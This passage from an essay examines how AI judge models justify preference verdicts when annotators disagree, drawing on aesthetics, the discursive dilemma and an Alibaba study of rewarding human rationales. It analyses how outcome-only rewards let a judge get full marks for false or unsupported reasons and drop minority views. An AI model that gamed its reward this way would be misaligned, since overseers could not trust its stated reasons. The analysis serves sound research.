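Another reply is that the two people don't really disagree. Perhaps "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse", and both people are reporting their preferences truly. Kölbel objects that we then can't describe a common kind of change of mind. Someone who looks at more paintings may decide that they were wrong to think Matisse better, even though they did prefer him at the time.

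Immanuel Kant similarly distinguished liking a wine from calling something beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he thought that we demand other people's agreement when we call something beautiful, but not when we say we like a wine. Annotation projects can collect either kind of judgment, depending on how they word the question. "Which response do you prefer?" asks annotators to report their own preferences, so two opposite answers can both be true, whereas "Which response is better?" asks for a claim about the responses, so the proof applies.

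Some philosophers hold that a judgment of taste expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Kölbel points out that if such judgments can't contradict each other, there is again no disagreement. If they can contradict each other, the proof works without the notion of truth, because it is still a mistake to judge that Matisse is better if he isn't.

Kölbel's own solution is to redefine a mistake as believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. Everyone in a room has the same perspective on the number of chairs, so two different counts can't both be right. People's perspectives on sardines differ depending on what they enjoy, so on this view Annotator 1 and Annotator 2 contradict each other and are both right.

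This solution has a drawback. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a disagreement of this kind never gives either person a reason to reconsider, although ordinary disagreements often do. Learning that a colleague chose the other response would then give an annotator no reason to reread the pair. In practice, though, neither annotator knows in advance that the disagreement is faultless. One of them may have misread something, so it is sensible for both to check.

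Philosophers haven't settled which of these views is correct, but developers don't need to wait for an answer. If realists are right, one of the annotators is mistaken, premise 2 is false, and a correct rationale may exist even if nobody can identify it. If Kölbel is right, premise 2 is true, but the argument still depends on premise 3, which sets too high a standard for rationales.

### What a correct rationale has to show

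Premise 3 requires a correct rationale to show that its verdict is right and hence that the other is wrong. People often accept reasons that do less, such as showing only that a verdict is permissible. For example, "The question is casual, so a brief answer is a reasonable choice" supports a vote for the short response without implying that a vote for the long one was wrong. But this is a weak rationale for a comparison, because it doesn't explain why the annotator chose one response over the other.

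A rationale can be more informative if it shows that its verdict is right by a stated standard. The short response is better if the standard is least reading time, since it is about 300 words shorter, while the long one is better if the standard is covering the most considerations. Both rationales can be correct, and each explains a preference.

The standard has to apply to the task. Otherwise correctness would be too easy, because almost any response wins by some standard. A judge could defend the long response for using the letter "e" more often. The standard might come from the user's request, the project's guidelines or, if the project asks for personal opinions, what the annotator cares about. Hume suggested the further limit that a work should be judged by how well it serves its purpose. He thought the purpose of history was to instruct and that of poetry to please. The necklace responses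 are supposed to help someone choose a gift, and using more "e"s doesn't help with that.

It is less clear whether every good reason depends on a general standard. In 1949 the philosopher Arnold Isenberg argued that in art criticism it does not. Avci (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*, sets out the three-part scheme that Isenberg was attacking, which is easy to apply to the necklace pair:

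- **Verdict:** the short response is better.
- **Reason:** it gets to the point in 53 words.
- **Norm:** any response that gets to the point quickly is better for doing so.

Without the norm, the reason doesn't imply the verdict. But the norm doesn't hold for every response, since a user who asks for a thorough comparison won't want 53 words. Isenberg thought every such norm in criticism fails in this way. One of his examples was a critic who praised the wavelike outline formed by the figures in an El Greco painting. Nobody believes a wavelike outline improves every painting, but the remark is still useful.

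Isenberg's explanation was that critics give "directions for perceiving". By mentioning the outline, the critic gets other people to look at the painting in a certain way, and they may then see what the critic admired. On this account, a reason can succeed without proving anything, but it can also fail, most obviously when the painting has no such outline.

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley disagreed. As Avci explains, he thought critics rely on a few very general principles, namely that unity, complexity and intensity tend to make a work better. More specific merits vary from work to work. For example, exact perspective is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, while its absence is a merit in a Cézanne still life. Beardsley also thought a critic's reasons should get people to acknowledge that a poem is good, whether or not they like it. Similarly, Annotator 1 could acknowledge that the short response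 is well written and still prefer the long one.

Later philosophers tried to rescue the norms by weakening them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), Stephen Davies limited each norm to one type of work, such as Hollywood Westerns, and John Bender treated norms as tendencies. But a norm about Westerns may still have exceptions, and critics don't usually say that a film they have watched is "probably" good. Critics would also have to learn any such norm from works they had already judged good without using it.

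Isenberg's argument seems strongest for poems and stories, where annotators can point to a line and ask others to reread it. It has less force where a project has written norms, such as the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines on length. An annotator who accepts the job accepts those norms, so a rationale that relies on them can be a proper argument. In either case, premise 3 is too demanding. A rationale can direct attention to a real merit, or show that a verdict is right by an applicable standard, without proving that everyone who chose differently was wrong.

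### Four disagreements

The argument fails for different reasons in different cases. Suppose a user asks for a product description of at most 200 characters. One response has 180 characters and the other has 260, and an annotator picks the longer one because its wording is livelier. If the annotator didn't notice that it broke the limit, they made an error and premise 2 is false. If they noticed but thought the livelier wording was worth it, the dispute is about how strict the limit is, and that question may also have a correct answer. For example, if the user's website cuts off descriptions after 200 characters, the longer response is useless as it stands.

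The necklace pair is different because the user set no limit. If the project asks for personal preferences, both annotators can be right, and each can give a correct rationale. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines put helpfulness first, so Annotator 2 can't justify preferring the short response by its length alone and has to argue that it is at least as helpful. Annotator 1 can reply that a list of factors is more helpful to someone who can't decide, and the guidelines don't settle which annotator is right.

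Suppose two annotators compare two poems about autumn. One rhymes and is easy to follow, and the other builds a single image over 20 lines. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment suggests how the annotators might disagree. Its 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges explained each choice in two to five sentences, based on extracts from the passages. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. A lay judge could correctly say that the rhyming poem is easier to follow, and an expert could correctly say that the other has the richer image. These statements are compatible, but premise 3 would wrongly rule out both rationales because neither shows that the other judge is mistaken.

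The experiment also shows that people's standards can change. A few weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the experts and told them that some of the passages they had preferred were by AI. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and some came to put more weight on the process and intention behind a text than on its beauty. An earlier comment about a passage's vivid imagery was still accurate, since the passage hadn't changed. But if a good text must also come from human effort, vivid imagery is no longer enough to justify the preference.

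Refusals are the hardest case. Zhang and colleagues found annotators divided over whether a chatbot should help design a game about overthrowing the US government. One annotator might prefer the response that helps because the game is fiction, while another might prefer the refusal because the game could make political violence seem acceptable. They could disagree even if neither had misread the responses.

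A written rule may not settle the matter, because people can interpret it differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule to "minimize harm", which could cover only physical harm or also emotional and reputational harm. Using 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, they tested rewriting ambiguous rules and telling interpreters how to read them, much as courts follow principles for reading statutes. Both methods made the interpreters' judgments significantly more consistent. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, though, because a clear rule can be a bad one.

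Many people also wouldn't treat this disagreement like one about sardines. Someone who thinks that the refusal protects lives won't accept that the opposite verdict is equally right from another perspective. Hume similarly thought that readers should tolerate unfamiliar customs in old poems, but he counted it as a real flaw when a poet described vicious conduct without disapproval. However, *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that people can disagree faultlessly even if there are moral facts, as long as "faultless" describes how they formed their beliefs, not whether both beliefs are true.

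A judge can safely make only a conditional claim about such a pair, such as "If the chatbot should refuse only requests that are likely to lead to physical harm, the helpful response is better, because this request is for a game." That claim can be correct even if the policy is wrong, so the judge shouldn't present it as settling whether the policy is right.

### Why a rationale can still be wrong

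If opposite verdicts on a pair of responses can each have a correct rationale, the pair has no single correct rationale, but it can still have incorrect ones. "Name a city in France" has many correct answers, but Madrid isn't one of them. Similarly, a judge writing about a matter of taste can choose among several correct rationales, but its rationale can still fail in at least three ways. The examples below are bad rationales for choosing the short necklace response, assuming that the project uses the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines.

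| Rationale | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The long response just recommends gold" | It makes a false statement, because the response only lists factors to consider |
| "The short response is about necklaces" | It doesn't support the verdict, because the same is true of the long response |
| "The guidelines always favor the shorter response" | It misreports the standard, because length matters only when the responses are otherwise equal |

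An outcome-only reward would still give all three full marks.

Every rationale should therefore pass three tests: its statements about the responses are true, its reasons support the verdict, and it reports its standard accurately. Whether the reasons support the verdict depends on everything that matters under the standard. For example, a rationale might accurately describe the long response as detailed but omit that one of the response's facts is invented. If the standard puts correctness above detail, the detail doesn't justify preferring that response.

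The third test also applies when the standard is personal. "I like short answers" may be an accurate report of Annotator 2's taste. "Nobody wants a long answer to a question like this" presents that taste as a fact about everyone, and Annotator 1 is a counterexample. Hume allowed people to favor one style of writing, but thought a critic was plainly wrong to approve of only that style and condemn all the others. A personal standard also has to fit the person's other behavior. Kölbel points out that if someone calls chocolate ice cream delicious but has no desire to eat it, people will doubt that they understand the word. If Annotator 2 claims to value brevity but picks the longer response in almost all the other pairs, brevity is probably not their real standard.

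Opposite rationales can pass all three tests. In a project that asks for personal preferences, Annotator 2 could write, "I prefer the short response because it answers a casual question in a few seconds." Annotator 1 could write, "I prefer the long response because it gives me factors to think about, and the prompt doesn't mention who the gift is for." If both annotators are sincere, neither rationale contains an error that the other annotator could correct.

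This matters for training methods that compare a judge's reasons with a reference rationale. If the reference is Annotator 2's sentence, a judge that writes Annotator 1's sentence will score badly although it has said nothing false. Even a judge that picks the short response may lose points for giving a different good reason. A mismatch with the reference is a reason to check the rationale, but it doesn't prove that the rationale is wrong.

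Some of the tests are easier to apply than others. Anyone can check whether the long response recommends gold or read the guidelines on length. Whether a reason supports a verdict is sometimes a matter of judgment, and annotators may disagree about that as well. One may think 300 extra words are a serious burden for somebody choosing a necklace, while another thinks they hardly matter. Some rationales will therefore remain contested after everyone has checked the facts, but the three in the table won't.

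## Explaining the majority verdict

Each response in a pair can have a correct rationale in its favor, but a judge usually writes only one rationale. Ordinary training teaches the judge to justify the verdict that most annotators chose.

### How training removes the minority's reasons

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the short necklace response, and a judge earns one point whenever its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen annotator. A judge that always picks the short response earns 0.6 points on average. A judge that copies the annotators, picking the short response 60% of the time and the long one 40% of the time, earns

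0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

As with the two-to-one vote, the judge does better by always siding with the majority. Squared-error scoring would instead reward it for reporting the true share.

The minority's reasons disappear along with its verdict, because training adjusts all the text the judge wrote, not just the last word. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, for example, had their judge write eight judgments of each pair and compared each judgment's reward with the group's average. If a judge starts by copying the 60/40 split, a judgment for the short response gets an average reward 0.08 above the mean of 0.52, and one for the long response gets 0.12 below it. Training therefore makes arguments for the short response more likely, until the judge almost never argues for the long one. This happens faster with majority labels, because a judgment for the minority verdict never gets any reward.

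The judge could still concede a point to the minority without losing reward, but the reward doesn't encourage it to. A rationale such as "The long response covers more factors, but most of them don't matter here" gets the same reward as one that ignores the long response. Outcome-only training also made the Alibaba judge much more likely to praise one response without comparing it with the other.

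The majority verdict is still a reasonable choice. A chatbot has to send some response, and if the developer knows nothing about the user, the short one is more likely to please. It is harder to say which reasons should accompany that choice.

### A majority verdict without a majority reason

Suppose the three annotators agree on a standard for the necklace pair. The long response should win only if its extra detail is useful and it is also easy to read. Otherwise the short response should win. They then answer as follows:

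| | Is the detail useful? | Is the long response easy to read? | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Long |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | Short |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | Short |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Short |

Each annotator applied the standard correctly, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Two of the three annotators accept each ground for preferring the long response, but only Annotator 1 accepts both, so the other two prefer the short one.

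Under the agreed standard, the short response can win only because the detail isn't useful or because the long response is hard to read. Two of the three annotators reject each of these claims, so any specific reason a judge gives for the majority verdict will be a minority opinion. The judge could write that the long response fails on one ground or the other, which Annotators 2 and 3 both accept, but a reader would not learn what was wrong with the response.

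In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe finding this pattern in courts with several judges and naming it the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. If the court votes on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If it votes on each claim separately, both claims pass and the defendant loses.

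List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, show that the problem can arise outside law, in any group that forms opinions on connected questions, so they call it the discursive dilemma. The group must either let the majority decide every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its answers consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. They also prove that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all voters alike, treat all questions alike, and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of group answers.

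Even a unanimous verdict can lack a reason that most voters share. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They all think the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three vote against the sacrifice even though a majority accepts each claim. An annotation project that kept only unanimous pairs could still include verdicts with no common reason.

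If three annotators answered the two necklace questions by tossing coins, the pattern would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. With more annotators, the figure would rise towards 25%. Real annotators don't answer at random, so the rate in preference data could be higher or lower.

### Whether the reasons have to add up

Kornhauser and Sager think the mismatch often doesn't matter. They imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, and Jane cares only about distance. Patricia thinks the bistro has the better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. The bistro is nearer, so Patricia and Jane vote for it. Although a majority wants food quality to decide and a majority thinks the rib restaurant has better food, it would be bizarre to overrule Jane's vote for that reason. People have the final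 say over their own preferences, so the group only has to count those preferences.

On this view, if a project asks annotators which response they personally like, the short necklace response wins two to one, and there is no paradox to solve. But this defends only the verdict and not any rationale for it. Suppose the friends said they had picked the bistro because the food was better. That would misstate the group's opinion, since two of them think the food is worse. They picked it because two people wanted to go there, for different reasons.

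Judgments, which Kornhauser and Sager define as claims that are right or wrong by some standard outside the speaker, are different because the group wants the correct answer. Neither counting votes on the grounds nor counting verdicts is always the more reliable way to get it. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 70% chance of being right about each ground in the necklace example. If the long response is both useful and easy to read, counting votes on the grounds picks it 61% of the time, compared with 49% for counting verdicts. If it is neither, counting votes on the grounds wrongly picks it 5% of the time, compared with 2% for counting verdicts.

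For this reason, Kornhauser and Sager suggest in *The One and the Many* (1993) that a court should acknowledge the paradox and hold a "metavote" on which method to use. Dataset builders could choose a method before collecting votes. If they asked only about usefulness and readability and worked out the winner from the answers, the long response would win and every step of its rationale would have majority support. But the judge would be defending a response that two of the three annotators rejected.

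Another reply is that the shared verdict can itself be the reason. Kornhauser and Sager describe a community in which a third of people would keep a restriction on abortion, a third would lift it for the sake of equality and a third for the sake of personal autonomy. Neither principle has a majority, but two thirds believe the law is unjust, and they may hold that belief more firmly than any principle behind it. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it is less helpful to a judge model, because telling readers that most people prefer the short response doesn't help them evaluate either response.

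*Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025) discusses plurality decisions, in which most members of a court agree on the outcome but no set of reasons has a majority. In one Canadian case, nine members produced four opinions, three of which supported the outcome. Lower courts in the United States partly solve this problem by looking for the narrowest ground, meaning the part of the reasoning that a majority clearly shares.

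Rich and Knowlton illustrate this with a hospital that sues for more funding. Four members of the court think the law entitles hospitals in heavily populated areas to an increase, two think it entitles every hospital to one, and three think it entitles none. Six members therefore agree that hospitals in heavily populated areas should get more money, and this becomes the rule. Whether other hospitals should too remains open.

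The same approach works for some preference pairs. If Annotator 2 thinks 356 words is too long for any chatbot response and Annotator 3 thinks it is too long for a casual question, both accept that it is too long for this question, and the judge can give that as the majority's reason. In the example with usefulness and readability, the two annotators' reasons don't overlap, so the majority shares only the verdict.

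### Different reasons for the same label

Annotators who agree on a label often have different reasons for it, which researchers call within-label variation. *LiTEx* (Hong et al., 2025) measured it in natural language inference, using 1,002 items from e-SNLI, a dataset of human explanations for inference labels. Each item had three explanations, which Hong and colleagues sorted into eight kinds of reasoning. Six rely on the text, such as pointing out that the premise doesn't mention something, and two rely on knowledge of the world.

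For 613 of the 1,002 items (61%), the explanations contained more than one kind of reasoning. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. In one example, an annotator objected that people don't usually wear a sweatshirt and a tank top together, and another that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Both highlighted the same words, so their reasons would have looked identical from the highlights alone.

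The 61% is a little too high as a measure of differences between people, because the researchers split some long explanations into parts, so one person's explanation could count as two kinds. Splitting added only 102 parts, so at least 51% of the items would have shown variation without it. The figure is too low in another respect, because two explanations of the same kind can give different reasons. The classification seems reliable, since two people who classified 201 other explanations reached a kappa of 0.86.

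The e-SNLI annotators explained labels already in the dataset, so the result doesn't show why anyone originally chose those labels. But their task was much like that of a judge writing a rationale for a fixed majority verdict, and they regularly gave different kinds of reasons.

Later studies look at reasons for different labels as well as reasons for the same label. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies the same eight categories to two more datasets whose annotators disagreed about labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares explanations for a text version and an image version of the same items. One annotator labeled both versions of an item a contradiction, the text version because a girl was playing and not learning a new program, and the image version because her parents weren't in the picture.

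The reverse also occurred, but in only 14 of 850 pairs of explanations. In one pair, the label changed from neutral to contradiction although both explanations were about whether the scene was in Colorado. A matching verdict is therefore weak evidence of a matching reason, and people with the same reason occasionally reach different verdicts.

These items are much simpler than preference pairs. A premise and hypothesis in the *LiTEx* data together contain about 21 words, while the two necklace responses contain 409. Longer texts give annotators more to mention, so preference rationales probably vary at least as much.

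### Scoring a judge's reasons against human reasons

A reference rationale uses human reasons as a standard for judges. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba made the most detailed attempt at this. They wanted to distinguish judges that reach the right verdict for good reasons from judges that reach it for poor ones. They call reaching the right verdict for poor reasons "deceptive alignment", although the term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals and their experiments don't involve concealment.

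Their method works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 breaks the annotators' comments on a pair into separate points, which the researchers call atomic reasons. It removes duplicates and vague remarks such as "overall poor". The researchers did this for 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, keeping only pairs with three to seven points. The average was 4.4.
2. The judge lists its own reasons, from most to least important, and then gives its verdict. Every judge may list only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so that a long list doesn't give it an advantage.
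3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if it makes the same point with the same evidence and 0 if it contradicts the human point or is too general.
4. A program finds the set of matches with the highest total score. Each reason can appear in only one match, so a judge can't cover the whole human list by writing that one response "ignores the instructions".

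The judge's score, called rationale consistency, is then

rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (total match score / number of human reasons)

The researchers give the example of a user who asks for ads for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and the instruction "count limit 100". The human annotators preferred Response B. They listed four points: Response A leaves out the name Tips, uses hashtags, and exceeds 100 characters, and Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The last point is a fault in the preferred response, so the list doesn't only support the majority verdict.

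OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, two models from early 2025, both picked Response B, so an outcome-only reward would have treated their judgments as equally good. The smaller model, o3-mini, gave as its reasons that the response said its ads were under 100 characters, used emojis and labeled each option. These reasons matched none of the four points, so it scored 0%. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the points (the missing name, the length and the missing idea), so it scored 75%.

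The example makes a persuasive case against o3-mini, which repeated Response B's claim about its own length and didn't mention checking it. But the human list is open to dispute, because the user didn't say what the limit of 100 applied to. The first ad in Response A has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them, and if the user meant 100 words, it is well under the limit. Somebody planning to post the ads on social media might also want hashtags. A judge that read the request in one of these ways would lose points without making a false statement.

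Across 19 models, rationale consistency distinguished between judges with similar verdict accuracy. The score for o3-mini was almost half that of o3, and even the best models scored only about 0.4. Replacing the model used for the matching step with a stronger one barely changed the scores. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but its results are still questionable because the list used for comparison is questionable.

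### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang and colleagues then used the human reasons in training. They multiplied two rewards:

total reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward is the usual 1 or 0 for the verdict. The rationale reward depends on how many human reasons the judge matches and how early they appear in its list. For each matched reason, the program calculates what share of the judge's reasons up to that point are matches. It then divides the sum of these shares by the number of human reasons.

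Suppose the human list has four reasons and the judge gives the right verdict. Here are the rewards for three possible lists:

| The judge's reasons, in order | Rationale reward |
|---|---|
| Match, match | (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50 |
| Match, match, false statement | (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50 |
| True reason that no annotator mentioned, match, match | (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29 |

The judge loses no reward for a false statement at the end of its list, but it loses two fifths of its reward for putting a true and important reason at the top if the annotators didn't mention it. The formula therefore trains the judge to put familiar human reasons first, which isn't quite the same as training it to give correct ones.

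Multiplying by the outcome reward also means that a judge gets no reward for defending the minority verdict, even if it gives exactly the reasons a dissenting annotator gave. But when the researchers trained with the rationale reward alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

The combined reward had a large effect on rationale consistency for HelpSteer3. The creative-writing column comes from a separate test with different annotators:

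| | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| After outcome-only training | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| After training with the combined reward | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The judge trained with the combined reward also almost never praised one response without comparing it with the other. Such praise made up 0.05% of its list items, compared with 62% after outcome-only training.

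The gain in creative writing was only about one percentage point over the untrained model. The training data came from HelpSteer3 and didn't focus on stories or film reviews, so some loss was likely. The combined reward prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused. Even so, learning the reasons people give for their HelpSteer3 preferences taught the judge little about the reasons people give for preferring one piece of writing to another.

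### Whose reasons are in the reference

Each HelpSteer3 list of reasons combines comments from several annotators. GPT-5 is instructed to keep only points about problems, remove subjective remarks and ignore statements that conflict with each other.

These rules would have a strange effect on the necklace example. Annotator 2 says the long response is hard to read, and Annotator 3 says its detail isn't useful. In each case, the other two annotators say the opposite. If GPT-5 ignores both conflicts, the list is empty and the pair drops out of the test. If it keeps only the comments against the long response, the list contains two complaints that no single annotator makes together, and two of the three annotators reject each one.

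The original annotation had already filtered the reasons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who collected the preferences, told annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". An annotator who likes short answers therefore had to describe the response instead, for example as concise. The team also kept only the three closest scores, which could remove an outlier's reasons.

Keyword counts for the NVIDIA dataset show that the remaining reasons aren't all about facts. About 49% of the written justifications contain a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 31% contain one related to length. The length words include both "concise" and "comprehensive", so length can count for or against a response. A judge trained to match such reasons learns the ones this group of annotators gave under these guidelines.

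Annotators also don't read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track how people read preference pairs. Annotators tended to skip the later part of a response, and they were more likely to reread the response they chose than the one they rejected. If they missed a serious mistake in the final paragraph of a 356-word answer, it wouldn't be in the reference list, and a judge that pointed it out would get no credit.

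To interpret a score of 0.37, we need to know how well one annotator would score when compared with the others. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba don't report this. They treat the low scores of the best models as evidence that models don't yet reason like people, but people might not score much higher.

One of their own examples suggests this. A user insists that a British politician admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. Response 1 suggests that a different politician may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains that this would have been a metaphor. Three annotators criticized the response, and GPT-5 turned their comments into three points: the claim has no source, the response doesn't directly reject the user's premise, and the discussion of metaphor is irrelevant.

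In the published comments, one annotator raised two of these points and another raised only one. A third came close to the point about the premise but was complaining about a mistaken name. Although their comments supplied the material for the list, these annotators would have scored about 67%, 33% and between 0 and 33% against it. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored 100%. A single example can't establish the human average, but it shows that a person can have a sound reason, agree with the majority and still score badly.

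The researchers could fairly easily measure how well people score by building each list from two annotators' comments and scoring the third annotator against it. If people averaged 0.4, the best models would already give human-like reasons, and training them to score higher would make their rationales resemble a merged list more than any person's reasoning. An average of 0.8 would make the researchers' conclusion much stronger.

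The creative-writing test is also restricted to the 207 of 350 pairs on which the annotators agreed. This excludes the 41% for which it was least clear what a correct rationale would be, so the low creative-writing scores come from the easier pairs.

The annotators' agreement on the winner doesn't mean that they shared a standard either. Their instructions were to judge the quality of the writing, not whether it was factual. In one printed example, two popular-science articles describe a device called Oz, and the main complaint in the final list is that one article mistakes the device for a professor and names the wrong journal. This is a good reason to prefer the other article, but a judge that followed the instructions closely would have missed it. Gemini 3 Flash merged the annotators' comments into this list and resolved any conflicts between them, so the list doesn't show how many annotators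 made each complaint.

### Gains on questions with checkable answers

The best defense of these reference rationales is that they made the judge more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models twice each, changing only the reward. They tested the resulting judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where most pairs contain a correct response and an incorrect one.

| Model and benchmark | Outcome-only reward | Combined reward |
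|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

These tests score only verdicts, so a judge can't do well on them by imitating the annotators' phrasing. Training on the human reasons seems to have taught the judge to look for real mistakes. In one example, a user asks how to stop a Python code converter from adding certain imports. The annotators noted that Response 1 recommends an option that doesn't exist. After outcome-only training, the judge praised Response 1 for using the correct option. After training with the combined reward, it found problems with the options in both responses.

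For such questions, it hardly matters that the list merges several people's comments. If one annotator spots an option that doesn't exist, anyone can check this, and the reason is good even if the other two missed it. The discursive dilemma therefore isn't much of a problem here. Differences between annotators may even help, because three people will find more mistakes than one.

The results don't show that the judge's improvement depended on these particular human reasons. It might have improved as much with reference reasons from other annotators, or from a strong model that had checked the facts. The combined reward also gave credit only for specific points, while the outcome-only reward accepted general ones, so comparing the two can't show whether the human reasons or the demand for specific points helped.

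The combined reward also helped when the researchers used the judge to train a chatbot. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, the chatbot scored 69.1% with the new judge and 62.0% with the outcome-only one. The researchers attribute the gain to the word limits and required elements that creative requests often include, which a careful judge can check. The chatbot may have become better at following instructions without becoming a better writer, so the higher score doesn't establish that the method works for taste.

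### Where a majority rationale is useful

A majority rationale works best when its reasons would hold whether or not most annotators agreed with them. If a response has a bug, a false date or a missing section, the judge can name the fault and a reader can confirm it. Reference rationales are a reasonable training signal in these cases, but the judge should also get credit for naming true faults that the annotators missed and lose credit for naming false ones. The Alibaba formula doesn't reliably do either.

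They can also work when a developer wants to apply a written policy consistently. The rationale can then cite the rule and the part of the response that breaks it. The rationale doesn't depend on how many annotators agreed, though the level of agreement helps show whether the rule is clear. If the annotators split because they interpreted the rule differently, a merged list of reasons would hide the problem the developer needs to fix.

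A developer may also need a default for users it knows nothing about, and majority verdicts are useful for this even in matters of taste. The rationale can list what the response's supporters liked, as long as it doesn't present one supporter's reason as everyone's. Before including a reason as the majority's view, the developer can apply the courts' test and ask whether most annotators would accept it. This requires a record of who gave which reason, which a merged list doesn't keep.

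The Alibaba reward is poorly suited to contested refusals and close comparisons of style. It gives no credit to a judge that argues for the less popular side, so the judge learns to write as if there were no case for that side. Removing such pairs from training would avoid this, but the judge would still be given similar pairs in use, and it would have learned to explain them as confidently as it explains a coding error.

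For the necklace pair, a judge could accurately write that the short response won two votes to one, and that one annotator found the long response hard to read while another found its detail unhelpful. It would be inaccurate to write that "annotators found the long response hard to read", because two of the three said it was easy to read.

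## Explaining a distribution of views

A distributional rationale explains a whole label distribution by describing how people's verdicts differ and why. For example, a judge might report that the short necklace response won two votes to one and give each annotator's reason, which explains the split rather than defending the majority verdict.

### What a distributional rationale contains

It has four parts:

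- the facts about the prompt and the responses that all sides accept
- the considerations that divide people
- which people give more weight to which consideration
- the estimated share of people who prefer each response, and the evidence for that estimate

The facts come first because they separate differences of opinion from mistakes. If some annotators preferred the long response only because they missed an invented fact in it, the judge should report the mistake and not present their votes as a viewpoint. The judge should also describe people by what they want from an answer, unless it has data linking a view to a particular group. Without such data, it could easily fall back on stereotypes.

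This constructed example for the necklace pair assumes that neither response contains a factual error and that the judge has seen the three hypothetical votes and the reasons for them.

Both responses leave the choice of metal to the buyer, and neither contains a factual error. The long one lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the short one says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. The prompt doesn't mention who will receive the necklace. People disagree about how much help the buyer needs. Those who want factors to compare tend to prefer the long response. Those who want a quick answer tend to prefer the short one, because they find the list hard to read or doubt that its factors would help them choose. About 60% of annotators would probably prefer the short response, but this estimate is based on only three votes, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere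 from 25% to 90%.

The 60% comes from a standard formula for small samples:

estimated share = (votes for the response + 1) / (total votes + 2) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60%

The formula assumes that, before anyone voted, every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Under this assumption, the true share has a 90% chance of being between 25% and 90%, and there is a 31% chance that most people prefer the long response.

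### How to score one

A developer can score the shares, the reasons and the factual claims separately. Squared error works well for the shares because a judge gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimates. The votes used for scoring should come from annotators whose votes the judge hasn't seen.

For the reasons, the developer can list the distinct reasons that new annotators give for each response and measure how many of them the rationale covers. It is important to do this for each side separately:

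coverage = ½ × (share of the short side's reasons covered + share of the long side's reasons covered)

In the example, two reasons favor the short response and one favors the long one. A rationale that gave only the two reasons for the short response would cover two thirds of a combined list, but its coverage under this formula would be 50%, because it omits the only reason for the long one. A language model could do the matching, as in the Alibaba experiments. A better test would be to ask the annotators on each side whether the rationale describes their reason fairly.

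For the factual claims, somebody checks each statement against the responses. Suppose that 100 new annotators split 55 to 45 in favor of the short response and give the same three reasons as before. Three possible rationales would score as follows:

| Rationale | Squared error of shares | Coverage | False claims about the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constructed example | 0.0025 | 100% | 0 |
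| "Everyone would prefer the short response, because the list is hard to read and its factors don't help" | 0.2025 | 50% | 0 |
| "People would split 55 to 45. Some want factors to compare, but others dislike that the long response recommends gold" | 0 | 50% | 1 |

The last rationale predicts the split perfectly but misdescribes the long response, so a good score for the shares shouldn't make up for a false claim. A developer who needs one number for training could give no reward to any rationale with a false claim and combine the other two scores for the rest.

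### Written reasoning narrows the judge's own scores

Writing tends to make a judge more certain of its own opinion, even though it seems natural for the judge to think through both sides in writing before estimating the shares. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score chatbot responses from 1 to 9. They recorded the probability each model gave to every possible score, such as 30% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 20% for an 8. The models gave their scores immediately in one condition and first wrote a short explanation in the other, a technique known as chain of thought.

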